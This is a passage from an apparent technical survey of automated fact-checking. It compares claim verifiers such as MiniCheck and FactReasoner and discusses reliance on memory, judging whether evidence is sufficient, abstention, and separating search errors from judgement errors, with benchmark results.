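*MiniCheck* solved this by having GPT-4 write the examples. One method starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits it into atomic claims, and for each one GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when taken together. For the claim about the county, the pair could be "The riots began in Los Angeles County" and "No American county has more inhabitants than Los Angeles County". GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences, which gives a supported example. To make an unsupported one, it rewrites the document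 without one sentence of a pair, and GPT-4 then checks that the remaining information no longer supports the claim.

The other method starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, a program deletes sentences from the section one at a time, and GPT-4 judges whether the remaining text still supports each part of the summary. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 more from ANLI, an entailment dataset, and trained a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 model.

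The small model reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on LLM-AggreFact, the collection of ten datasets also used to test claim splitting. GPT-4 reached 75.3%. Checking all 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. AlignScore, an earlier specialised model, had reached 70.4% after training on 4.7 million examples, so the design of the examples seems to matter more than their number.

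Despite its average score, the small model did worse than GPT-4 on WiCE, whose claims come from Wikipedia articles and whose evidence is the web pages those articles cite. The small model scored 72.2% and GPT-4 scored 80.4%. The gap is much smaller for simple claims. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compared verifiers on about 3,000 atomic claims that people had extracted from biographies and labelled for FActScore. The small model had a macro-F1 of 0.827, and GPT-4o had 0.840.

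Larger versions followed, including a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck from the company Bespoke Labs, which LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* introduced as the new leader. By November 2026, a newer kind of model held the top five places. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, describe these "decision models", which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. The best, Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and averages 79.45% across eleven datasets. The benchmark has grown since 2024, but we can compare the systems on the original ten.

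| Verifier | WiCE (%) | ExpertQA (%) | Average of the original ten datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters (2024) | 72.2 | 59.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 (2024) | 80.4 | 59.2 | 75.3 |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 87.1 | 60.4 | 78.4 |

Verifiers have improved a lot on WiCE but hardly at all on ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions. ExpertQA's labels may be part of the reason. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed a sample of 100 ExpertQA claims, half of them labelled unsupported. After the review, only 29 had that label, and 14 were too ambiguous to label.

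### Language models as verifiers

A general-purpose language model can act as a verifier without further training. The prompt contains the evidence, the claim and instructions for choosing a verdict, and may include worked examples. Seo and colleagues compared twelve such models with the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck on claims from 14 datasets. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved all but one of the language models. With these examples, OpenAI's now-superseded o1 had the highest macro-F1, at 88.7%, compared with 81.2% for MiniCheck.

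Most of MiniCheck's deficit came from claims that require several steps of reasoning. On HoVer, a dataset of such claims about Wikipedia, it scored 74.9% and o1 scored 85.3%. Seo and colleagues then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model twice, once on ANLI alone and once on ANLI plus 25,200 synthetic claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. The added claims raised its HoVer score from 75.6% to 81.0%, so small models can learn much of this skill from suitable examples.

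The original *MiniCheck* setup also makes multi-hop claims harder to verify than necessary. It checks a claim against each document separately and accepts it only if at least one document supports it on its own, so the claim about the county would fail even if the search had found both pages. Joining the documents would fix this, but *MiniCheck* found no need for it in its datasets.

Small differences between verifiers' scores may reflect errors in the labels more than differences between the models. Of the 1,749 claims that Seo and colleagues collected, 117 had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. Correcting or removing these raised o1's score from 72.7% to 85.4% when it was given no worked examples, and MiniCheck dropped from second place to fifth. However, the review probably favoured language models, because people re-examined a claim only if at least one of four language models had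 disagreed with its label and three automatic judges had approved that model's reasoning. Mistaken labels that all four models agreed with stayed in place.

Hobbs and Hinson more recently tested a frontier model, which they don't name, on 2,992 LLM-AggreFact claims. Given each claim with its document and a single instruction, the model had a balanced accuracy of 79.6%. Two commercial decision models scored 78.7% and 77.8% on the same claims. The frontier model accepted 79.7% of supported claims and caught 79.5% of unsupported ones, while the decision models accepted about 89% and caught about 67%. A decision model would therefore be a poor choice for finding errors in a mostly accurate text, despite its nearly equal overall score.

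GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, combines the three models. It asks the two decision models about each part of the claim, consults the frontier model unless both are confident that the claim is supported, and counts a contradiction only if two models agree. On the sample it scored 80.0%, too close to the frontier model's score to show an improvement. Compared with the frontier model, it accepted more of the supported claims (82.5%) and caught fewer of the unsupported ones (77.5%), as expected when two models must agree on a contradiction.

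Some small verifiers now also write out their reasoning. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter verifier trained to write an explanation before its verdict. Seo and colleagues found that such reasoning didn't change their small model's results, but it lets a person see where a verdict went wrong.

### Weighing passages that disagree

None of these methods specifies how much weight to give each passage when two of them conflict. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) uses probabilities to weigh them. It treats every claim and passage as either true or false. Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, and each passage with 0.99, because the method assumes that the knowledge source is reliable. A language model then classifies each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or being unrelated to it, and assigns a probability p to that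 relation.

If a passage supports a claim, the passage is unlikely to be true while the claim is false, so that combination has a weight of 1 − p. If a passage contradicts a claim, the two are unlikely to both be true, so that combination has a weight of 1 − p. In each case, the other combinations of true and false have a weight of p.

Suppose the claim is that the riots lasted two months. One passage mentions "April and May", and the model takes this as support with a probability of 0.8. Another passage states that the riots ended after six days, and the model finds a contradiction with a probability of 0.9. These are the probabilities in Marinescu and colleagues' own example. To get the total weight for "true" and for "false", we multiply the claim's starting probability by a term for each passage, which allows for the passage itself being true or false:

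True: 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.5 × 0.800 × 0.108 = 0.0432

False: 0.5 × (0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) × (0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.5 × 0.206 × 0.900 = 0.0927

The probability that the claim is true is 0.0432 / (0.0432 + 0.0927), or 0.32, so the system rejects it. Soleimani and colleagues' rule would have accepted it because one passage supports it.

The starting probabilities can reflect how much a source is trusted. If the passage about the six days came from a doubtful website and started at 0.6 instead of 0.99, the claim's probability would rise to 0.64 and the verdict would change. But a second copy of the "April and May" passage would also raise it to 0.64, although a copy adds no information. FactReasoner removes duplicate passages, but two pages that repeat the same mistake in different words would both count. GauntletScore has a rule that evidence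 with a common origin counts only once.

Marinescu and colleagues tested FactReasoner on the FActScore biographies, retrieving three Wikipedia results for each claim. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, FActScore's prompt had an F1 of 0.73. FactReasoner had an F1 of 0.71 when it compared each claim only with its own three passages, and 0.83 when it compared each claim with the passages retrieved for every claim in the biography. Adding relations between passages left the score at 0.83.

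The gain therefore seems to come from sharing passages between claims rather than from the probabilities. A passage retrieved for someone's birthplace may also mention their first job, and FActScore's prompt did not include these extra passages. However, a biography with 31 claims can have up to 93 passages, so sharing them can require 2,883 comparisons instead of 31 prompts. Sharing also depends on a good model for the comparisons. With a small entailment model in place of Llama, it lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.53 and raised the average number of claims judged to be contradicted from 5 to 16 per biography.

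### Answering from memory

A language model can judge a claim using facts it learned in training instead of the evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to check claims without any evidence, and it gave a verdict on about half of them. Such verdicts may well be correct, but they don't show whether Wikipedia supports the claim, and they may be based on the same error that produced it.

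*Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by giving verifiers FEVER claims that were supported or refuted. Each verifier named the sentences behind its verdict. The researchers deleted those sentences and asked again, repeating this four times. A verifier that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". The table, calculated from their results, shows the share of claims for which the verifier still gave the original correct label.

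| Verifier | All sentences (%) | After one deletion (%) | After four deletions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.2 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80.8 | 20.1 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after ordinary training on FEVER | 96.2 | 85.8 | 85.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after REAL training | 95.7 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

After one deletion, the remaining sentences may still contain valid evidence, so those figures make the problem look larger than it is. Other evidence is less likely to remain after four deletions, yet GPT-4o-mini still gave the original label for almost a fifth of the claims. None of the models tested is a current frontier model, so the figures may not apply to the strongest verifiers of late 2026.

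REAL, the researchers' remedy, trains the verifier on each claim twice. The correct output is the label and its evidence when all the sentences are present, and "not enough information" when the evidence is removed. Three language models first search for valid evidence that FEVER's annotators missed, to avoid leaving any behind.

The contrast with ordinary training is less striking than it looks in the table, because the researchers left out FEVER's "not enough information" claims and the ordinarily trained model therefore had no examples of that answer. On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about climate change, REAL was less accurate than ordinary training when the evidence was present, labelling 74.9% of claims correctly compared with 84.5%. Some of this loss may come from the model answering "not enough information" too readily.

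Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, studied what happens when a model's memory conflicts with the evidence. They asked seven models about each claim repeatedly without evidence, then gave each model accurate evidence where it had been wrong and false evidence where it had been right. Accurate evidence corrected GPT-4o-mini only 25% of the time when it had been consistently wrong, while false evidence misled it 60% of the time when it had been consistently right. The two groups contain different claims, and those that a model consistently gets wrong are probably harder to judge even with evidence.

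They also collected true claims about recent events from Wikipedia's current events pages, keeping only those that the models got wrong without evidence. Given the right evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still wrong on 74% of them, GPT-4o-mini on 44% and Llama 3 8B on 3%. But false evidence also misled Llama most often, so its low error rate here doesn't make it a good judge of evidence.

Sun and colleagues count it as a success when a model keeps a correct answer despite false evidence. That is sensible if the aim is to find the truth, and their instructions let the models use both memory and evidence. But it is an error if the verdict is meant to describe what Wikipedia supports. Their remedy prompts the model several times with the evidence and several times without it, and favours whichever set of answers is more consistent. A checker using this method would sometimes report an answer from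 the model's memory as a verdict based on Wikipedia.

### Guessing from the wording of the claim

A verifier can also learn how false claims are usually worded and ignore the evidence. FEVER's annotators often made a claim false by inserting "not", so a model trained on their work may learn to refute claims that contain the word. To test for this, researchers train a classifier on the claims alone. If the wording gives no clue to the label, the classifier should be right about a third of the time on a test set with equal numbers of the three labels. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that claim-only classifiers do much better than that on FEVER.

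Deleting the evidence can't distinguish reliance on the claim's wording from reliance on memory, because both leave the verdict unchanged. Deng and colleagues attribute the unchanged verdicts in their test to memory, but the version of Llama with ordinary FEVER training may have relied on wording as well.

The usual remedy is contrastive data, in which the same claim appears with evidence that leads to different verdicts. For example, "The riots lasted six days" could appear once with a passage that confirms it and once with an altered passage in which the riots lasted two months. The wording of the claim then gives no clue to the label. *MiniCheck*'s training data pair the same claim with a document that supports it and with one that lacks a necessary sentence. REAL's pairs are only a partial remedy. They teach a model to detect missing evidence, but when evidence is present, the model could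 still use the claim's wording to choose between "supported" and "refuted".

Adversarial tests reword a claim to see whether the verdict changes when it shouldn't, but it is hard to reword a claim without changing its meaning. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite false FEVER claims so that a verifier would no longer refute them. In one test, a Gemma-based verifier had correctly refuted 375 claims. Rewrites that left out or weakened details changed its verdict on 294 of them, but according to the researchers' automatic check, only one rewrite still made the original false claim. That check agreed with human judgement 87.5% of the time, so the exact count is uncertain, but most of the apparent failures were probably reasonable verdicts on different claims. For example, one rewrite of the false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* was made in 2010 gave the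 year as 2007, which is correct.

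## When is the evidence enough to settle a claim?

Evidence is sufficient for a claim if a verifier can answer "supported" or "refuted" from that evidence alone. Sufficiency depends on both the claim and the evidence. A sentence that places the Los Angeles riots in "April and May 1992" is sufficient for the claim that they took place in 1992, but not for the claim that they lasted two months, because it doesn't give the first or last day. If a second sentence states that the riots ended after six days, the combined evidence refutes the two-month claim.

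Evidence can be relevant to a claim without being enough to settle it. The sentence about April and May is clearly relevant to how long the riots lasted, but it doesn't establish their length. Evidence can also be insufficient when the claim is true. The riots began on a Wednesday, but a verifier given only the April and May sentence should answer "not enough information" to a claim about the weekday. Even sufficient evidence can be wrong, as when a mistaken date in Wikipedia leads a verifier to reject a true claim.

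### The standard of proof

The people who design a check decide how strong the evidence must be. For FEVER, Thorne and colleagues required "strong reason to believe" that a claim was true or false, and told annotators to use common sense but not their own knowledge of the world.

These instructions conflict over the claim "Shakira is Canadian". Under the guidelines, a sentence calling her "a Colombian singer" does not refute it, because people can hold two citizenships. Only something more explicit would, such as a sentence stating that Canada had denied her citizenship. But common sense suggests that a Colombian singer is probably not Canadian, and knowing that people can hold two citizenships is itself knowledge of the world.

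The annotators added their own rules for similar cases. A sentence that calls someone an actor doesn't refute the claim that he was a lawyer, since people can have several jobs. A list of an actor's films doesn't refute the claim that she appeared in another one. Refuting that claim requires evidence that she was born after the film's release or made her debut years later. But a sentence that gives someone's birthplace does refute a claim that they were born elsewhere, because a person has only one birthplace.

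Some rulings were more lenient. Under the guidelines, annotators could settle the claim that John McCain is a conservative using two facts: he was the Republican nominee in 2008, and the party's ideology is American conservatism. These facts leave room for doubt, because a nominee can disagree with his party. Yet a similar doubt, that a Colombian can have a second passport, kept annotators from settling the claim about Shakira.

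Saeed and Razniewski set a stricter standard for checking gpt-5-mini's encyclopedia. The evidence must state the claim or directly imply it. The claim about McCain would probably fail that test. Two careful checkers can therefore reach different verdicts on the same claim from the same sentences. A stricter standard also raises the share of claims judged "not enough information", even if the model's answers and Wikipedia stay the same, so scores from checks with different standards aren't comparable.

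### Do verifiers notice when something is missing?

In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted parts of good evidence to test whether verifiers would detect the gap. They removed either a whole sentence or, using a grammatical parser, an optional part of one, such as an adjective, a date or a subordinate clause. The remaining text still read as normal English. In one example, the claim is that Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for *Natural Born Killers*. Without the word "heavily", the evidence shows only that he revised it.

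The claims came from FEVER, HoVer and VitaminC, which was built from factual edits to Wikipedia. Three models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) had judged these claims correctly with the full evidence. The researchers selected 1,000 cases in which all three models found the shortened evidence still sufficient, 1,000 in which all three found it insufficient, and 1,000 in which they disagreed. Human annotators judged the same cases, which became a test set called SufficientFacts.

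The annotators confirmed 972 of the 1,000 cases that the models had unanimously labeled insufficient, but only 570 of the 1,000 that the models had unanimously labeled sufficient. The models' shared errors were therefore mostly cases where they labeled incomplete evidence as sufficient.

Missing sentences caused more of these errors than missing parts of sentences. Where the models agreed that the evidence was still sufficient, the annotators disagreed in 275 of 400 cases with a deleted sentence and in 155 of 600 with a smaller deletion. Models could make the same error on claims like the one about the most populous county, because if the search misses the sentence that gives the county's rank, the remaining evidence still mentions both the riots and the county.

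Among the smaller deletions, the models were worst at detecting missing adverbial modifiers, such as "heavily", finding only 21% of them. Missing subordinate clauses were the next hardest to detect. Missing dates were the easiest, at 63%, followed by numbers. Perhaps a missing year is easier to detect because a sentence without its adverb still matches nearly every word of the claim. ALBERT detected the most gaps but was also the most likely to reject evidence that was still sufficient. BERT detected the fewest gaps and was the least likely to reject sufficient evidence.

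To train the models to notice gaps, the researchers made similar deletions in the training data. They gave one model a shortened text as an example of insufficient evidence only if the other two both judged it insufficient. This requires no human labels, and it works because the models are nearly always right when they agree that something is missing. The researchers also chose a distractor, a sentence from the same document that shared many words with the claim. They added it to the full evidence without changing the label, and used it alone as another example of insufficient evidence.

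This training raised macro-F1 on SufficientFacts by 5.6 to 16.8 points, depending on the model and dataset. The largest gain was for BERT on HoVer, from 58.2 to 75.0. On the ordinary test sets, the gain was at most 2.6 points, which suggests that few cases in those tests depend on judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

Evidence for a different claim is easier to recognise. When the researchers paired FEVER claims with evidence for another, similarly worded claim, RoBERTa answered "not enough information" 82% of the time before the extra training and 95% afterwards.

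Xing, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *COMMUNITYNOTES*, trained models directly on the human labels in SufficientFacts. The best reached an F1 of 0.908 at spotting insufficient evidence, a modest gain over always answering "insufficient". Annotators had judged the evidence insufficient in 2,225 of the 3,000 cases, so always giving that answer would score about 0.85 on a test with the same mix. Models trained only to predict whether users of the social network X would rate an explanatory note as helpful reached at most 0.808. The researchers point out that helpfulness differs from sufficiency, since readers can reject a note as argumentative even when it has enough evidence.

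### Examples of insufficient evidence have to be made

A verifier needs training examples of insufficient evidence, but fact-checking datasets often lack them. FEVER's annotators recorded no sentences for claims labelled "not enough information", so anyone training a verifier on FEVER has to supply some text as the evidence for these claims.

Thorne and colleagues tried two ways of doing so. One used a random sentence from anywhere in Wikipedia, and the other a sentence from the page their search ranked first for the claim. The table gives the results for their better verifier, first with the annotators' evidence and then in the full system, which retrieved its own evidence.

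| Text used as insufficient evidence | Accuracy with annotated evidence (%) | Label accuracy, full system (%) | Label and evidence both correct, full system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sentence | 88.00 | 50.37 | 23.53 |
| Sentence from the top-ranked page | 80.82 | 52.09 | 32.57 |

Random sentences look better in the first column because they make the test easier. If the evidence for a claim about the riots is a sentence about a Norwegian lake, the verifier only has to detect that the subject is different. A real search returns sentences about the riots, and the verifier trained on random text tended to classify these as supporting or refuting the claim even when they were not enough to settle it.

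The two systems are less than two points apart in label accuracy but nine points apart when the evidence must also be correct. The verifier trained on random sentences recognised fewer of the claims labelled "not enough information", the only label that earns credit without evidence. More of its correct labels were "supported" or "refuted" for claims where the system hadn't found the recorded evidence, and those earn no credit under the stricter rule.

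Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, studied the problem more systematically with a test protocol called NEI-CAP. They worked mainly with SciFact, a dataset that pairs scientific claims with abstracts of research papers, and made insufficient evidence in five ways:

- *Placeholder:* a fixed marker meaning that there is no evidence.
- *Random text:* evidence from an unrelated claim or document.
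- *Fixed position:* sentences from predictable places in a document, chosen from those that aren't evidence.
- *Near-miss:* text that shares many words with the claim, found with BM25, but doesn't settle it.
- *Cited paper:* text from a paper associated with the claim, but not the part that settles it.

Researchers trained the same DeBERTa model separately with each of five kinds of insufficient evidence, then tested every version on all five kinds. Each test set had 76 supported claims, 40 refuted claims and 61 with insufficient evidence, and only the insufficient evidence differed between sets.

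Near-misses and cited papers can contain real evidence by accident, so two people reviewed 250 such cases. In 27 of them, the text did support or refute the claim. The researchers kept 54 hard examples from the valid cases out of training. In these, the evidence was related to the claim but insufficient to settle it.

| Insufficient evidence used in training | F1 on the same kind | F1 on near-misses | Hard cases recognised (%) |
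|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Fixed position | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.0 |
| Random text | 0.995 | 0.445 | 21.6 |
| Cited paper | 0.578 | 0.508 | 67.9 |
| Near-miss | 0.675 | 0.675 | 69.1 |
| All five kinds mixed | not applicable | 0.802 | 91.5 |

The F1 scores are for the label "not enough information" only. The model trained on placeholders was perfect on placeholders but recognised none of the 54 hard cases. On average it gave "not enough information" a probability of 1.3% in the hard cases, and it labelled 87% of them "supported". With so few cases, its true success rate could be as high as 6.6%, which would still be very poor. RoBERTa and SciBERT, a model for scientific text, also had a perfect F1 on placeholders and an F1 of zero on the hard cases in all five training runs.

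Training on near-misses raised the share of hard cases recognised to 69%, and training on a mixture of all five kinds raised it to 92%. A mixture of the three easy kinds reached only 18%, so variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. Even with the full mixture, the model did better on easy evidence than on hard evidence, with an F1 of about 0.90 on placeholders and 0.80 on near-misses.

In 114 cases, the real evidence was replaced with other sentences from the same document. The DeBERTa model trained on placeholders recognised 90% of these as insufficient. However, the replacement texts averaged about 24 tokens, compared with 217 for the other hard cases, and a placeholder has only two. The model had probably learned to label short evidence "not enough information" rather than to judge whether the evidence settled the claim.

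Qiu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose language model. With instructions alone, it recognised 96% of the hard cases, partly because it answered "not enough information" for 45% of all claims, when the correct share was about 35%. After training on placeholders, it recognised 1%. After training on all five kinds, it recognised 86% and was a better verifier overall, with its F1 on refuted claims rising from 0.53 to 0.80. A language model that checks claims by following a prompt may therefore avoid this failure, while a small verifier trained for the task can learn it from poorly chosen examples.

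There is less evidence on Wikipedia claims. The F1 of baseline models trained on placeholders also fell from 1.000 to 0.000 on FEVER near-misses and on HoVer claims with one necessary fact removed. For example, one model gave a 98% probability of being supported to the HoVer claim that Brett Herron's team competes in two rugby competitions, although a supporting fact was missing. But no one checked by hand that the remaining evidence in these tests was insufficient. The main results come from scientific abstracts, small models and 54 hard cases. Each test also used only one kind of insufficient evidence, whereas a real search returns a mixture.

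Despite these limits, the study gives good reason to distrust a "not enough information" score reported without explaining how the examples were made. It may also help explain why a verifier becomes less accurate on unsettled claims when it has to work with a full Wikipedia collection.

### Judging sufficiency separately

A program can also check whether the evidence is sufficient before it attempts a verdict. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces such a test for systems that answer questions from retrieved text. Under its definition, the text is sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question, even an incorrect one, so the test doesn't need an answer key. For the riots, the question would be how long they lasted, and "ended after six days" would be sufficient, while "April and May" would not.

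Their definition also sets a standard of proof. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. This inference relies on knowledge of geography, which FEVER's annotators were supposed to set aside.

To label texts automatically, Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since superseded. They prompted it to list the questions that lead to an answer, work through them, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. The prompt included a worked example, in which the question is when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the example's text, the publisher was the British Railways Board, which existed from 1963 to 2001, so the text is sufficient.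 On 115 difficult cases labelled by people, Gemini was right 93% of the time with the worked example and 87% without it.

A cheaper alternative used a 24-billion-parameter model that could read only short texts, so the researchers divided the evidence into chunks and counted the whole as sufficient if any one chunk was. Its judgments matched the human labels 88% of the time, but like *MiniCheck*'s document-by-document method, it can fail when the evidence for a multi-hop claim is spread over several chunks.

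Joren and colleagues then had several models answer the 115 questions, 63 with sufficient text and 52 without. With groups this small, one answer changes a figure in the table by about two points.

| Model | Sufficient text: wrong (%) | Sufficient text: declined (%) | Insufficient text: wrong (%) | Insufficient text: declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3 | 1.6 | 40.4 | 50.0 |
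| GPT-4o | 12.7 | 4.8 | 15.4 | 61.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 11.1 | 36.5 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4 | 3.2 | 34.6 | 55.8 |

The larger models usually answered correctly when the text was sufficient, but when it wasn't, they often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, also made many mistakes with sufficient text. The gap between Gemma and the larger models was much wider on FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts. Gemini answered 89% of these questions correctly and Gemma 28% when given text that the automatic test rated sufficient. A better search would therefore help Gemma less than it would help Gemini.

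Models also answered more often when given retrieved text. In one comparison, Gemini declined every question when it had no text, but only 18.6% when text was provided. Some of the added answers were correct, but the researchers suggest that the mere presence of text may increase a model's confidence. In a fact check, the same effect would lead a model to give a verdict based on sentences only loosely related to the claim.

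In *Sufficient Context*, larger models erred by answering too readily, but *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* found a larger model too reluctant to settle claims. The second study gave two Qwen 3.5 models the annotators' evidence for 300 real-world claims, mixed with passages about other claims. Although 45 claims were labelled "not enough information", the 9-billion-parameter model gave that answer 93 times and the 27-billion-parameter model 151 times. The larger model recognised 44 of the 105 supported claims, compared with 72 for the smaller one. Together, the studies show that a larger model isn't reliably better at judging whether evidence is sufficient. They don't show that size has opposite effects, because they used different models and tasks.

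When the second study removed the annotators' evidence and left only passages about other claims, its verifiers still gave a verdict on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of those verdicts may have been correct, since models can answer from memory and a passage about another claim may be useful.

### What to do when the evidence falls short

The simplest response is to abstain, which means giving no verdict. Whether this is better than guessing depends on the cost of an error. Suppose that a correct verdict is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention is worth 0. If a verdict has a probability p of being correct, its expected value is p − (1 − p)c, which is positive only if

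p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong verdict does as much harm as a correct one does good, the verifier should answer whenever its estimated probability of being correct is above 50%. If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%.

The smaller Qwen model gave 153 correct verdicts of "supported", "refuted" or "conflicting evidence" and 50 wrong ones, while the larger one gave 118 correct and 28 wrong. The smaller model therefore gave 35 more correct verdicts and 22 more wrong ones. By the same scoring, the larger model is better only if a wrong verdict does more than 35/22, or about 1.6, times as much harm as a correct one does good. A newspaper that prints corrections might accept fewer correct verdicts in exchange for fewer errors, but someone screening a long text for claims to recheck might not.

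When one method abstains, a system can also fall back on another's verdict. The same study tested a procedure in which models propose quotations for and against a claim, another model checks them, and the verdict is based only on quotations that pass. The procedure abstained on 132 of the 300 claims, including 63 that the 9-billion-parameter model had judged correctly in a single reading. Used alone, it was right on 164 claims, compared with 186 for the single reading. Keeping the single reading's verdict wherever the procedure abstained raised the total to 195.

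In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) split scientific claims into minimal conditions and tested each against the evidence before choosing to support, refute or abstain. They found that accuracy varied only modestly across six language models and that abstention was critical to controlling error. The second finding is partly true by definition, because a system that answers fewer claims makes fewer mistakes. A fair comparison also needs the share of claims that each system answers.

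Abstaining on the right claims is difficult. Even large models often fail to do so, according to *Twin Worlds* (2026). Pavlíček and colleagues report that no system in the second public competition on AVeriTeC scored above 0.1 on claims with too little evidence or on claims with conflicting evidence.

Training a model to decline can have the opposite effect. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 multi-hop questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient text with "I don't know". Before this training, the model declined 11.8% of test questions and answered 59.4% wrongly. Afterwards, it declined 2.2% and answered 74.8% wrongly. When trained on the same questions with all their original answers, the model never declined, so the "I don't know" examples preserved some abstention, but less than the model had shown before training.

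They had more success with a separate program that combined the sufficiency label with the model's estimate of its confidence and withheld answers that scored below a chosen cut-off. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers rose by 2 to 10% for some models and datasets. They didn't withhold every answer based on insufficient text, because models got 35% to 62% of those questions right by remembering the answer, filling a gap in the text or guessing. Keeping such answers makes sense for question answering, but a correct answer from memory is not enough in a check against Wikipedia, so a strict cut-off on sufficiency is easier to defend there.

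A program that lacks enough evidence can search again before abstaining. *MiniVer-V* (2026), which checks claims in short videos, adds evidence piece by piece until it reaches a sufficiency threshold, and answers "insufficient" only when no candidates are left. That answer then means the search failed, so the model doesn't have to learn it as a third label from constructed examples.

A second search doesn't always help. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* reports an earlier experiment in which a 9-billion-parameter model judged 100 claims, searched once more and judged them again. It got the same 50 claims right both times. ElementCheck's second search helped much more, perhaps because it targeted only what the first evidence hadn't settled.

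A program has to identify missing information before it can search for it. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) describes a method for question answering that prompts a language model several times to suggest what information a text lacks. The model then checks whether the text contains that information after all, and the result determines whether the text counts as sufficient.

For the claim that the riots lasted two months, such a method could report that the evidence doesn't include the date they ended. A program could then search for that date, and a person could look it up in a minute, whereas the verdict "not enough information" doesn't identify what is missing.

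## When a check goes wrong, was it the search or the judgement?

A wrong verdict doesn't show which step caused it. If a program answers "not enough information" to a claim that Wikipedia supports, the search may have missed the evidence, or the verifier may have received it and failed to use it. Researchers tell these faults apart by comparing the sentences that reached the verifier with those that annotators recorded as evidence.

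Thorne and colleagues examined 961 failures of the first FEVER system by hand, counting a correct label without correct evidence as a failure. The search had found no correct evidence in 560 cases (58%). In 133 cases (14%), the verifier had received suitable evidence but misjudged it. By this count, search errors outnumbered errors of judgement by about four to one.

The ratio probably overstates the role of the search, because a verifier cannot misjudge evidence it never receives. When given the annotators' evidence, this system's verifier still mislabelled about a fifth of claims. A perfect search might therefore have turned roughly a hundred of the 560 search failures into failures of judgement.

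In another 210 cases (22%), the system found valid evidence that the annotators had missed. This is not surprising, since the annotators had recorded only 72% of the evidence that experts found. The label was correct in 274 of the 961 failures, so in some of the 210 cases the system was presumably right and was marked wrong only because its evidence was not in the annotations. In five cases, the system's evidence contradicted the annotators', either because it was about something else with a similar name or because Wikipedia was inconsistent. For example, Pakistan's economy was ranked 41st in the world on one page and 42nd on another.

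Faulty dataset labels are still a problem. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models classify 40 apparent errors from four datasets. Both models attributed 38% of them to wrong or debatable labels. The models agreed only moderately with each other, so the figure is rough, but Usmanova and colleagues conclude that label noise alone could explain a gap of less than about five points between two systems.

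### Errors with the evidence in hand

Pavlíček and colleagues designed an experiment to separate search errors from judgement errors. They used 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, which includes claims written to defeat fact-checking programs, and 100 from AVeriTeC. They checked each claim twice, first against a small collection built from the annotators' evidence and then against a full one. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model judged each claim from at most eight passages.

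With the small collections, a single search gave the verifier complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Accuracy was still only 81.0% on FEVER, 74.2% on FEVER 2.0 and 65.0% on AVeriTeC. A program that always answered "refuted" would have scored 66% on AVeriTeC, though it would have got every claim with a different verdict wrong.

The most common error on claims with evidence was answering "not enough information" when the correct label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened with 34 claims, and the verifier had complete evidence for 33 of them. The verifier itself gave that answer for 15 of the 33, while for the other 18 it gave a different answer that the program then overrode.

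In the first group, the verifier seems to have applied a stricter standard of proof than the annotators. For example, it did not count a sentence calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as evidence against the claim that it is a horror film. On AVeriTeC, it had passages tracing four claims to satirical or fabricated news sites, but it judged that these didn't establish whether the events had happened. It also failed to divide one number by another to check a percentage. Claude, an AI model, sorted these cases by cause, and no one independently checked the sorting, so the reasons are less certain than the counts.

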